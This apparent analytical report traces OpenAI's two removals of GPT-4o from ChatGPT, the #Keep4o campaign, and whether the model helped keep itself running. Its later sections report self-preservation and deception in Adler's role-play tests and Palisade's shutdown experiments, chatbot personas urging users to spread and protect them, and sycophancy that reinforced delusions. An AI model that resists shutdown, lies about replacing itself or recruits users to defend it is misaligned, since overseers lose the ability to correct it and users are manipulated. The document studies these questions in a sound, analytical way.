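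Someone who used GPT-4o only to write advertising copy might never have noticed the switching. Campaigners started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. A month later, users were still complaining on Reddit and OpenAI's forum about replies that suddenly became shorter and less nuanced, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog*. Some suspected, without proof, that OpenAI was using cheaper models when demand was high. They had no easy way to tell whether OpenAI was switching models for safety or to save money.

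OpenAI kept the switching in place even though, like the August removal, it came without notice, affected the same users and provoked the same campaign. The company had defended the August removal as a way to simplify a menu, a goal it could easily give up. It would have been much harder to tell the public that it was abandoning a safety measure because some users disliked it.

### Altman's assurance in October

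On 28 October 2025, Altman took questions in a live broadcast titled "Built to benefit everyone", and many viewers asked about GPT-4o. According to Tom's Guide, he said the model was not healthy for minors but OpenAI had no current plans to retire it, adding, "We want adults to make choices as adults". He also said people who wanted a chatbot that spoke more emotionally should have that option.

The exact wording is a little uncertain because the Tom's Guide report was a live blog, and it misidentified Altman's fellow speaker, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as Mira Murati, who had left the company in 2024. But the substance fits what Altman and Turley had said in August, and nobody appears to have made a firmer promise. A company can truthfully say it has "no current plans" to remove a model one month and announce the removal the next.

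A subscriber could still reasonably have taken it as reassurance, and that reassurance lasted 93 days. An earlier sign came on 18 November, three weeks after the broadcast, though few ChatGPT users would have seen it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company told developers that day that chatgpt-4o-latest, the version closest to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, would leave the API on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat wrote at the time that the notice raised questions about how long the model would stay in consumer products.

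### More adjustable replacements

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o unnecessary. Its developer documentation dates GPT-5.1 to 13 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 to 11 December. The company later said complaints about losing GPT-4o had directly shaped both. Users could pick a basic tone, such as "Friendly", and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. OpenAI also said it had improved the models' support for developing creative ideas, the use it had singled out when explaining why it had restored GPT-4o.

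This probably worked for people who had preferred GPT-4o's style or used it for brainstorming. It was less likely to satisfy those who regarded GPT-4o as a particular companion. A "warmth" slider can make a model more affectionate, but someone who had asked for a lost partner could easily find the offer insulting. Users' complaints about GPT-5.2 showed that many campaigners still thought the new models merely imitated GPT-4o.

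The replacements did not last long either. OpenAI removed the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, 26 days later. A user who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in January therefore had to move again in March. GPT-5.1 had defenders too. One contributor to the forum thread *Deprecation notice* linked to a post titled "Replacement Is Not Migration", a request to restore GPT-5.1 to ChatGPT, and wrote that newer models had not fully preserved its behavior.

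### The lawsuits

Keeping GPT-4o also carried a legal risk that had been less visible when OpenAI restored it. Families began suing the company in August 2025 over harm they attributed to ChatGPT. 量子位 reports that plaintiffs filed seven more suits together in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Its October 2026 account mentions no verdict or settlement in any of these cases.

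The lawsuits may have led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. As long as the company offered the model, it risked new claims, and plaintiffs could argue that it had put a product back on sale after learning that it endangered some customers. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it: the seven suits were filed in November, and OpenAI announced the retirement in January.

But OpenAI's removal of the model does not look like an emergency response to legal danger. The company kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about three months after the November lawsuits. It removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, although campaigners had shown far less attachment to them. According to OpenAI, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. The announcement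 did not mention lawsuits, but a company being sued would be unlikely to say that its product was too dangerous to keep. The legal risk probably made OpenAI less willing to restore the model again, even if it did not determine the removal date.

### February 2026

OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. It said that it had made the improvements users had asked for, that most use had shifted to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that removing older models would let it focus on the ones most people used, and acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

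Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and Turley had compared this to the notice OpenAI gave in its API. ChatGPT subscribers got 15 days, which was short by that standard. Developers using chatgpt-4o-latest, which was much the same model, had received 91 days. OpenAI's policy for developers now sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants. Only preview models, which OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on, can be retired with about two weeks' notice.

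Campaigners posted even more than they had in August. They shared screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and revived an old petition, which passed 20,000 signatures. When Altman appeared on the live podcast TBPN on 6 February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman did not directly address the removal, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and no longer an abstract concept.

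In August, Altman had replied to similar pressure with "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Six months later he treated the same messages as evidence of a problem. When Fortune asked for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the company's announcement. Users who had learned in August that enough protest would bring the model back were trying the same tactic again, but conditions had changed.

Besides protesting, some users tried to train their own copy of GPT-4o, using the API and material from the original model. Anyone who thought this would work had less reason to keep fighting for the model's return to ChatGPT, so continued API access may have helped OpenAI a little, as it had in August by making restoration easy. But chatgpt-4o-latest left the API four days after the removal. After that, developers had only the dated snapshots, all of them older than the warmer update of March 2025, so most people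 who loved the later version could no longer get it through the API.

### What the 0.1% figure means

OpenAI used the 0.1% figure to show that hardly anyone still wanted GPT-4o. The figure may well be accurate, but it included free users, who made up the great majority of ChatGPT's users and could not choose the model. The share was much higher among people who had a choice.

The share of subscribers who chose GPT-4o can be estimated by dividing the number of people who chose it by the number who paid, but neither number is known exactly. Quiroz-Gutierrez took 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users, or about 100,000 people. The daily figure looks low for a service with several hundred million weekly users. If OpenAI's 0.1% instead referred to all 900 million weekly users, 900,000 people chose GPT-4o.

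The number of subscribers is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE's August 2025 figure of about 5 million was probably much too low, so the table also shows the result for 50 million, which is deliberately high.

| Users in OpenAI's count | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 5 million subscribers | Share of 50 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 900 million | 900,000 | 18% | 1.8% |

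The true share among subscribers was therefore probably between 0.2% and a few percent. The 18% figure combines the largest possible number of GPT-4o users with a subscriber count that is almost certainly too low. A share of 2% would be twenty times what OpenAI's announcement suggested, but still a small minority.

These calculations treat every subscriber as opening ChatGPT every day. Among subscribers who were active on a given day, the share choosing GPT-4o must have been higher. A daily figure also misses people who used the model once or twice a week, perhaps only when they were upset.

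ChatGPT's design further reduced GPT-4o use. GPT-5 and its successors were the default, so subscribers had to select GPT-4o themselves. In a petition published on 2 February, users complained that ChatGPT had kept moving them to GPT-5 for months and that they had to switch back by hand. Since September, even subscribers who selected GPT-4o might get a different model for sensitive conversations. Some of these subscribers had presumably stopped trying to use GPT-4o.

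Before August 2025, the same effect had worked in GPT-4o's favor. As the default, it answered hundreds of millions of people who had never expressed a preference, so its large share of use was little indication of how many would miss it. Altman had promised to let usage decide the model's future, but usage depends heavily on which model the company makes the default. In a fairer test, OpenAI would have offered a group of subscribers both models with equal prominence and counted their choices over a month.

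Whatever the reasons behind the figure, OpenAI could see from it that removing GPT-4o on 13 February would change ChatGPT for very few people.

### The campaign after the removal

On 28 February, just over two weeks after OpenAI removed the model, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters. They brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. One participant later wrote that they had stated their demands and left nothing behind.

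The largest petition, "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT", started in April 2025, four months before the first removal. It had already passed 20,000 signatures in the weeks around the second removal, and had 23,930 on 11 October 2026. It gained fewer than 4,000 in those last eight months, which suggests the campaign survived but had largely stopped growing. The total is a poor guide to how many people still missed the model, because anyone can sign in a few seconds.

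As the prospect of restoration faded, some campaigners instead petitioned OpenAI on 2 February to release GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a license for non-commercial research. By October the petition had 472 signatures, about 2% as many as the petition for access. Few people may have heard about it. Weights are also of little direct use to someone who wants to resume a conversation in an app, because running such a model takes expensive hardware and some skill.

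At the end of July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by a digital rights organization in Austria, more specifically asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a license that also allows commercial use. It argued that OpenAI's August 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous behavior. Those ratings did not cover emotional reliance, the main worry about GPT-4o, and they predated the version the coalition wanted. If OpenAI would not release the weights, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete them.

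On 7 October, a longtime campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed an archive policy for retired models. Under it, OpenAI would release only the trained model and keep its data and methods private. The proposal was part of a new burst of attention that made the campaign a trending topic on X. 量子位 notes that the campaigners' requests had become steadily smaller, from returning the model to not deleting it, and that OpenAI had answered none of the recent ones.

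### The end of API access

The October campaign had a deadline because OpenAI planned to shut down the first GPT-4o snapshot, dated 13 May 2024, on 23 October 2026. It had told developers on 22 April. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the snapshot among its upcoming shutdowns, so it presumably ended access on schedule.

In early October, campaigners could still point out that other versions remained in the API. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut those down too. The two remaining snapshots of the text model, from August and November 2024, are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027.

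| Version of GPT-4o | Announcement | End of public access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| May 2024 snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The last of these notices is about three months, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. OpenAI gives no such reason in its list of shutdowns. On 30 October, a user complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the January shutdown came "without required notice". The post had 200 views and no replies by mid-November.

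Developers had objected more loudly to the April announcement. In the *Deprecation notice* thread, one called the loss of customized models terrible news because people had spent so much time adapting them. Another threatened to switch to open models or to those of the French company Mistral. These complaints were about instrumental dependency, since the customers' software might stop working properly. OpenAI did not change the October date for them either.

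Ordinary public access to GPT-4o as a text model will end on the January shutdown date, though some speech models with "4o" in their names will run for a few weeks longer. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so a large customer may be able to pay for access that an individual can't get.

### The two removals compared

The obvious difference between the two removals is that OpenAI gave notice of the second, which probably helped the company. The notice was short, but it kept OpenAI's promise to warn people, so campaigners could no longer say that their model had vanished overnight. It also gave people who used GPT-4o for work time to test another model. But notice can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI introduced the September switching without warning and did not reverse it.

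Better replacements also only partly explain why the second removal held. They may have satisfied people who had only wanted a warmer tone, but most of those who protested in February had seen GPT-5.2 and rejected it. OpenAI did not need their approval for the removal to hold.

More importantly, the second removal drew fewer objections from people who weren't attached to GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI replaced the default model for hundreds of millions of people on the day its new router broke. Attached users, annoyed professionals and customers who simply thought GPT-5 was bad all complained at once, and restoring GPT-4o was a quick way to satisfy many of them. By February, the launch problems were long over. The attached users were still posting, but most of the others had stopped complaining.

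Attachment to GPT-4o was probably not enough on its own to make OpenAI reverse the August removal. If it had been, the second protest should have succeeded too, since the people behind it were at least as determined. Attachment still mattered in August, because without it fewer people would have asked for GPT-4o by name, but the protest seems to have also needed the failed launch of GPT-5 to succeed.

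OpenAI also had stronger reasons not to give way the second time. In August it could restore the model for a while and see who used it. Another restoration would have shown campaigners that they could get any removal date changed, and those still using GPT-4o in February were the least likely to accept a later one. With lawsuits pending, the company would have had to explain why it had twice put the same model back on sale.

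| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for ordinary users | 15 days |
| Share of use | Default model for all users; exact share not published | 0.1% of users a day, or perhaps 0.2% to a few percent of subscribers |
| Replacement | GPT-5, on its first day and with a faulty router | GPT-5.2, two months old and with adjustable warmth |
| Cost of keeping the model | Low, because OpenAI still ran it for developers | Probably still low in computing, but with lawsuits pending and another old model to maintain |
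| Protest | Attached users together with many people angry about the launch | More posts, but from a narrower group |
| Outcome | Promise of return after about 26 hours; back in the menu for all paying users on 12 August | No restoration; the last text snapshots in the API due to end on 14 January 2027 |

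## Whether GPT-4o helped to keep itself running

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, some people who worry about AI risk said the model had resisted its own shutdown, which other models had done only in experiments. In the strongest version of this claim, GPT-4o had brainwashed ordinary people, who then brought it back after OpenAI switched it off.

Critics replied that this blurs two hypotheses. In one, a model tries to stay switched on and acts to that end across many separate conversations. In the other, a company trains a model to flatter people, who come to like it and protest when the company takes it away, although the model never aimed at this. The critics thought the second was correct and warned that people who talk as if GPT-4o had schemed will find it harder to be taken seriously if a model ever does. The claim's author accepted the distinction and supposed that flattery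 explained most of what had happened, but maintained that the GPT-4o case showed that a model can have this effect on people, and that a future model might use it deliberately.

Others in the debate thought both hypotheses left out a third possibility, that a model supporting whatever its users want will also support them when they want to save it, and may help them plan how. The three accounts differ on how GPT-4o would treat a user who wanted it gone.

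| Account | Why users campaigned for GPT-4o | If a user asked for help in getting GPT-4o removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The model pursued its own survival and steered them into defending it | It would resist, or try to change the user's mind |
| Popularity | They liked the model and acted on their own | Its answer would make no difference to the campaign |
| Amplification | They wanted the model back, and it had strengthened that wish as it strengthened others | It would help as eagerly as it helped its defenders |

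All three could be true of different users. Someone who used GPT-4o only for advertising copy could miss it without any encouragement. A user who confided in it every night for months may have come to see their relationship the way its replies described it.

### Little opportunity in August

GPT-4o had almost no chance to organize the first protest. OpenAI gave ordinary users no notice of the removal before 7 August, and Altman promised to restore the model about a day later. A Plus subscriber who found GPT-4o gone on Friday morning and wanted ChatGPT's help writing an angry post would have had to ask GPT-5.

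Some people kept GPT-4o for longer or never lost it. But most of those who complained about losing it could not have been taking instructions from it at the time, so any influence it had on them must have come from earlier conversations.

ChatGPT's memory also carried information only between one user's chats, so it did not let copies of GPT-4o coordinate across users. This weakens the intent account less than it may seem to, because every copy ran on the same weights and could behave similarly without coordinating. If GPT-4o tended to tell lonely users that no other model would understand them, it could have done so in thousands of conversations, and those users would have been more willing to protest.

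GPT-4o had a much better opportunity to help keep itself running in February 2026, because users had 15 days' notice of the removal and could discuss it with the model every day. They posted more than they had in August, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal. The model apparently encouraged at least one user to accept it. The Chinese user who held a funeral for her GPT-4o "husband" said it had asked her to think of its successor as their child. A model trying to keep itself running would have had little reason to say that. But one anecdote can't show how GPT-4o usually talked about its removal, and OpenAI may have trained it to reassure people.

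### Adler's role-play tests

The most direct evidence for the intent account comes from experiments. Two months before the first removal, Steven Adler asked in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI* (2025), whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid a shutdown. Adler had left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns.

He had GPT-4o act as software that people relied on for their safety. As "ScubaGPT", for example, it helped scuba divers monitor their vital signs. It was then told that safer software was available, and it could either replace itself with that software or only pretend to. Other scenarios involved diabetics' blood sugar, an autopilot and soldiers on a battlefield. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* reported that the model sometimes replaced itself and sometimes only pretended to, even when this endangered the user. iAfrica reported that it kept control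 up to 72% of the time and that the results varied significantly with how the scenario was framed.

This result is a reason to worry about letting a language model run diving equipment, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o had a goal of its own. Adler's prompt gave the model a character to play, a threat to that character and a secret way to escape the threat. In stories about computers, a setup like this often leads to deception, and a model that has learned from such stories may continue the prompt in the same way.

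Replacing ScubaGPT also would not have ended GPT-4o, which would have gone on answering hundreds of millions of people. If the model was protecting anything, it was a fictional product it had been playing for a few lines. A useful comparison would be to ask GPT-4o whether to replace a program it was not playing. If it kept that program as often as it kept ScubaGPT, the cause would be a preference for leaving things alone or poor judgment about safety, not self-preservation.

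The 72% figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of what the model usually did. The effect of framing matters more. A person who wants to stay alive wants to however the question is worded. If small changes to a story determine whether GPT-4o deceives the user or lets itself be replaced, then the story explains much of the behavior, though a weak or inconsistent goal could produce the same pattern.

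Adler himself raised another problem. When he showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it was a test, the model said yes almost every time. It might therefore choose differently in what it took to be a real emergency. But his question suggested the idea of a test to a model that was inclined to agree, so the answer does not show that GPT-4o suspected a test when it made its choices. The post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that telling models they might be in an evaluation made them behave only slightly better, which suggests that suspecting a test may not affect their choices much. The post attributes self-preservation in such tests mainly to the instructions the models receive.

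The same doubt applies to tests of other models. Palisade, a research group that studies whether models obey shutdown commands, found that models disobeyed far more often when told "you will never run again". The resistance persisted after Palisade tried to make its instructions clearer, so it concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. Adler defended such research in October 2025, in remarks reported by CleanTechnica (2025). He said that AI companies generally don't want their models to misbehave like this "even in contrived scenarios", and that the results still show where safety techniques fall short.

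He is right about that, but a failure of safety training is different from a campaign. In his own tests, GPT-4o stayed in place by lying about a software update. To support the intent account of the August protest, an experiment would have to show the model recruiting its users, for instance by telling a user who asked for a recipe that OpenAI might soon remove GPT-4o and that she should write to Altman.

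### Lopez's survey of AI personas

Some chatbots did urge their users to act for them. The fullest description is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post from the month after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other websites, avoiding AI in case it sabotaged the research.

The accounts belonged to people who said their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a lasting character with its own name and interests. So many of these characters were preoccupied with spirals that Lopez called them Spiral Personas. A typical user had an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes one long unused, and began showing an interest in ChatGPT in April 2025. In May the user introduced the persona to others, often with a long manifesto the persona had written, and by the summer the chatbot was writing nearly all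 of the account's posts.

Many users and their personas then began a project together. Some published "seeds", prompts intended to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some made "spores", files that described a persona in enough detail for it to reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Others founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights or wrote texts they hoped would end up in future models' training data. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes similar behavior, in which a chatbot picks a name, commonly Nova, expresses interest in sharing its experience and may suggest that the user post about it on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk.

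According to Lopez, GPT-4o started the vast majority of these cases. Other large models could continue a persona once it existed, but GPT-4o seemed to produce one "out of nowhere". Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. That timing fits the update of 27 March better than the memory feature of 10 April or the flattering update at the end of April. Lopez also tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

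GPT-4o's lead is partly due to how much people used it. Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT's queries, so if all of ChatGPT's models were equally likely to produce a persona, about 65 of every 100 ChatGPT cases would have begun with GPT-4o. Lopez doesn't give the actual number. If it was 90, a query to GPT-4o would have been nearly five times as likely to lead to a case as a query to another ChatGPT model (90/65 divided by 10/35 is about 4.8). If it was 75, the ratio would have been about 1.6. Lopez often inferred the model from circumstantial evidence, so even the rough proportion is uncertain.

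Public posts pose a bigger problem, because users whose persona tells them to post are far more likely to appear in a search of posts. For example, 1,000 of 100,000 people with a chatbot companion might have one that urges them to post publicly. If half of those 1,000 did so, and 0.5% of the other 99,000 posted for their own reasons, a researcher would find 500 users whose persona had urged them to post and 495 whose persona had not. Such personas would make up about half the sample but only 1% of the whole group. Lopez's survey is good evidence that these personas existed and describes them usefully, but it can't show how common they were among GPT-4o's users.

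### What the personas wanted, if anything

"Parasite" here means a persona that harms its users, mainly by feeding false beliefs. Lopez distinguished between agentic parasites, which deliberately use people to spread, and emergent ones, which happen to behave in ways that spread them. Lopez thought the most likely explanation was mostly emergent parasitism by personas that were not malicious. Lopez also thought that many other personas were harmless and that some had even prevented a suicide.

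Lopez was less certain about the August protest. At first it seemed to Lopez that GPT-4o had found a working tactic by luck. By September Lopez was "not so sure it was luck anymore", and added that future models would know about the tactic anyway. But this suspicion is about the wider pattern, and the timing of the first protest is evidence against it.

The survey's best argument for intent is that people with widely varying interests ended up posting about the same things, such as spirals, recursion and awakening. Some users were upset to find that others had published what they thought were their own private discoveries. If each user's wishes had determined what the persona said, the results should have been as varied as the users.

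*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, explains why this kind of agreement proves less than it seems to. Witnesses who agree are convincing only if they could not have copied one another. Chatbots learn from largely the same text, and the users in the survey were exchanging seeds and posts, so one would expect the personas to share language even if none was reporting anything real. The critic makes this point about "ache", a word many personas used for the gap between conversations and which Lopez thought might be a sign of sentience. It applies equally to a wish to survive. The response suggests asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the end of a chat to see whether they use the same language.

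The critic also objects to Lopez's view that the persona is the agent and the model is only what it runs on. If most cases began with GPT-4o and few began with other models, then something in GPT-4o's training made these personas likely.

Many personas encouraged their users to move them to another model, which is another reason to doubt that the personas are evidence of GPT-4o trying to save itself. Moving might preserve the persona, but it doesn't keep GPT-4o running, and a user who believes her companion now lives happily on a rival's service has less reason to demand that OpenAI bring GPT-4o back.

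### Users had reasons of their own

One commenter on Lopez's post thought that the talk of parasites overlooked what the people involved believed. The commenter said that Christianity could be described as a strange text that infects its hosts, who then put up large buildings and gather in them to read it aloud. That description might be accurate, but it would miss that Christians believe the text is true and act accordingly. Similarly, someone who believes that a chatbot is a sentient being in distress will naturally try to help it. On this view, the behavior is misguided altruism and can be explained without supposing that something is manipulating the users.

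Lopez answered that good motives don't settle the matter, because an ant infected by the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez also thought that many users acted partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Another commenter argued that people can study how an idea spreads without deciding whether it is true.

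Both sides have a point about the people in the survey, but most #Keep4o posts can be explained without supposing that GPT-4o prompted users to defend it. Users wrote that they had lost a creative tool, a choice they had paid for or a friend who had helped them through a bad year. Replika's users protested similarly in 2023, though that app's technology was far less capable. People also campaign to save radio programs, pubs and discontinued soft drinks.

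Attachment to GPT-4o also doesn't show that a user had been manipulated. Some people may have found it more attuned to them than GPT-5, benefited from that, and reasonably resented losing it over harm it did to other people. The popularity account fully explains their reaction.

It works less well for users whose wishes changed as they talked to the model. Lopez thought many of the people with projects had not been the type to start one. They may well have acted on sincere beliefs, but a chatbot had helped form those beliefs.

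### A model that encouraged almost anything

On the amplification account, that could happen without GPT-4o having a goal. GPT-4o had learned to agree with its users, even about bad business plans, so if a user said that OpenAI had no right to take it away, it was likely to tell her that she had seen something important.

Suppose a user says in July, a little sadly, that she would miss GPT-4o if it ever went away. GPT-4o might reply that what they have is rare, where a less warm model might say that its successor will probably be better. She repeats the thought a little more strongly the following week, and GPT-4o agrees again. After a month she believes the bond is irreplaceable, although the model has only built on what she said. When OpenAI removes GPT-4o in August, she is ready to protest without further prompting.

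In the survey, Lopez noticed that a few personas opposed "Spiralism", the quasi-religious ideas that most of the others promoted, and that these personas seemed to mirror their users' opinions. The amplification account predicts this, whereas a model with a fixed agenda should have argued with skeptical users, or at least not joined them. Lopez also noted that personas' demands for AI rights usually matched values the user already held.

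Other observers described GPT-4o as unselective about what it reinforced. *AI Craziness Notes* (2025), a post by Zvi, discusses tests of how chatbots respond to people who show signs of delusion. It concludes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet will reinforce certain types of things, whereas "GPT-4o reinforces anything at all".

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic had also tested GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models for sycophancy and self-preservation, among other things. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* (2025), the most alarming results involved models cooperating with human misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than expected when users asked for plainly harmful things. This excessive compliance is more consistent with amplification than with a model that had its own plans.

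The evidence for amplification is still indirect. It shows that GPT-4o encouraged all sorts of wishes, presumably including the wish to keep GPT-4o. A researcher could test this by asking the model for help with two letters to OpenAI, one to keep GPT-4o and one to remove it, and comparing how warmly it responds and how much it adds unasked. Developers can still run this test on the snapshots left in the API, but those are older than the version most campaigners wanted. OpenAI could get better evidence by searching its stored conversations for the first mention of saving the model and checking whether the user or GPT-4o raised it.

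For now, popularity combined with amplification is the most plausible explanation. People liked GPT-4o for ordinary reasons, and its tendency to agree with users probably deepened the attachment of those who talked to it most. The intent account fits the timing worst, and it requires a hidden goal to explain events that the other two accounts already explain.

### Protest messages written with AI

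In November 2025, OpenAI staff were receiving threatening messages from people angry about GPT-4o, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a machine-generated summary of a podcast segment. Many of them appeared to be AI-generated. The segment presented the messages as an early sign of what a far more persuasive AI might do if it controlled such a campaign.

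The summary is a poor source. It attributes the report to Rune Kvist of AIUC, a different company, without explaining how he knew what OpenAI's employees were receiving. It also describes the messages as demands for the model's return, although paying users could select GPT-4o at the time and OpenAI had not yet announced the second removal. The senders may have been free users, or subscribers angry that ChatGPT was switching their sensitive conversations to another model. The summary may also have misreported the story. People are also unreliable at recognizing machine-written text by eye.

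Even so, AI probably wrote some of the protest. The campaigners used ChatGPT heavily, and someone who asks it to draft an email to her landlord will probably ask it to draft one to OpenAI. GPT-5 or a competitor's model could do that just as well as GPT-4o.

A machine-written message is therefore very weak evidence of who wanted to send it. If the user asked for a firm letter and the model wrote one, she wanted to send it. If she said only that she was upset and the model offered to write to OpenAI's staff, the model amplified her distress into a protest. The intent account would be supported only if the model proposed the letter to users who had shown no interest in the subject. The letter could be identical in all three cases, so a reader would need the conversation that produced it to tell them apart.

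However, AI can make a campaign look larger no matter who is behind it. Someone who would have written one message in an evening can send fifty, each worded differently, and an employee who receives them may think they came from fifty people. The studies of #Keep4o can't show how much of the campaign's volume was produced this way.

### Survival without a wish to survive

A model can also benefit from attachment it never sought. Suppose companies remove 100 models over several years. Twenty inspire strong attachment, and protests persuade the companies to restore 40% of them. The other 80 have few defenders, and the companies restore only 5%.

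| | Models removed | Chance of restoration | Models restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspire attachment | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Do not | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| All | 100 | 12% | 12 |

Models that inspire attachment made up 20% of those removed but 67% (8 of 12) of those restored. The companies' decisions alone produced this difference, and the models did nothing to bring it about. Someone who looked only at the 12 restored models might notice how many had devoted followers and wrongly suspect that the models had a strategy.

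The same reasoning applies to personas. One that describes the end of a chat as a kind of death gives its user more reason to save it than one that says a cheerful goodbye. After a year of users copying the characters they couldn't bear to lose, most of the copies will speak of death. This would happen whether the personas were lying, sincere or incapable of either, so even a persona that seems kind and asks only for company can belong to a pattern that spreads and harms its users.

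One objection is that this isn't evolution in the biological sense. Natural selection requires offspring that inherit their parents' traits with small variations. A model has no offspring, companies copy its weights without errors, and engineers decide what the next model will be like. In the example, the eight restored models stay in service longer, but they pass nothing on to later models.

However, companies can supply the missing inheritance by reusing the data and methods behind their popular models. If they built the next 100 models in the same proportions as the 12 survivors, about 67 would inspire attachment. After another round of removals at the same rates, these models would make up roughly 94% of those restored (26.7 of 28.3). Engineers can also make new models less likely to inspire attachment. OpenAI has done both. It trained GPT-5 to flatter less than GPT-4o, then made GPT-5's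 successors warmer because people had complained.

The actual removals show little selection so far. OpenAI brought back at least five of the eight models on its August removal list for some paying users, and only GPT-4o had a mass following. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini got about as much extra time in ChatGPT as GPT-4o did, even though hardly anyone campaigned for them.

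## What the episode shows about switching AI systems off

Stuart Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) describes "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to warnings about the technology. This switch-off objection holds only if five separate claims are true, and the return of GPT-4o is evidence about only two of them.

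| Premise | How it could fail | GPT-4o in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the danger | The harm is hidden, or happens too fast to follow | Untested, because OpenAI was simplifying a menu |
| Someone has the means to turn the system off | Copies run in many places, or the system prevents it | Never in doubt |
| Someone has the authority | Nobody can give the order, or several bodies must agree | Never in doubt, because OpenAI owned the model |
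| They choose to do it | Losing the system costs too much | OpenAI removed the model, but had underestimated the reaction |
| The system stays off | The operator gives way, or someone restarts it | OpenAI promised to restore it after about 26 hours |

All five premises have to hold at once. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones above it do, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. Someone can therefore be fairly confident of each premise and still have little reason to rely on the conclusion.

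The August 2025 backlash is the clearest evidence on whether an AI system stays off after it is removed. It is harder to interpret as evidence about whether an operator will choose to remove a system in the first place, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o without hesitation. But an operator that remembers the backlash will expect one next time, and may delay a removal it would once have made without much thought.

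### The untested premises

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o by changing what ChatGPT offered, but shutting down every copy could be much harder. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that Microsoft ran its own service for an earlier model, GPT-4, so Microsoft would have had to act too. Both companies probably also had experimental copies that nobody had listed in one place.

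The same article describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft turned it off after 16 hours. A week later, Microsoft accidentally turned Tay back on. Nobody had campaigned for its return, so carelessness alone can bring a system back.

Russell's own reply to the objection is that a superintelligent system would have foreseen the attempt to switch it off and taken steps to prevent it. An objective that it could not achieve while switched off would be reason enough, even without a wish to live. GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from removing it, so its case neither supports nor weakens this argument.

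OpenAI needed nobody's permission to remove its own product, but it is less clear who could order an unwilling company to withdraw one. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill's name suggests that its sponsors see a gap in existing law.

### Dependence as an obstacle, from 1863 onward

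The idea that people could have an off switch and be unable to use it is older than computers. *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, proposed destroying every machine at once. Butler expected readers to object that this was impossible, and replied that their objection would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

A man with a hammer could destroy a steam engine, but Butler's proposal to destroy the machines was impossible because people needed them. Butler was too quick to infer that this need amounted to enslavement. People can't give up farming either, and few would say that wheat has enslaved them. Dependence is dangerous only if the thing people depend on may also harm them. To argue that machines might, Butler supposed that they would keep developing until they surpassed their makers.

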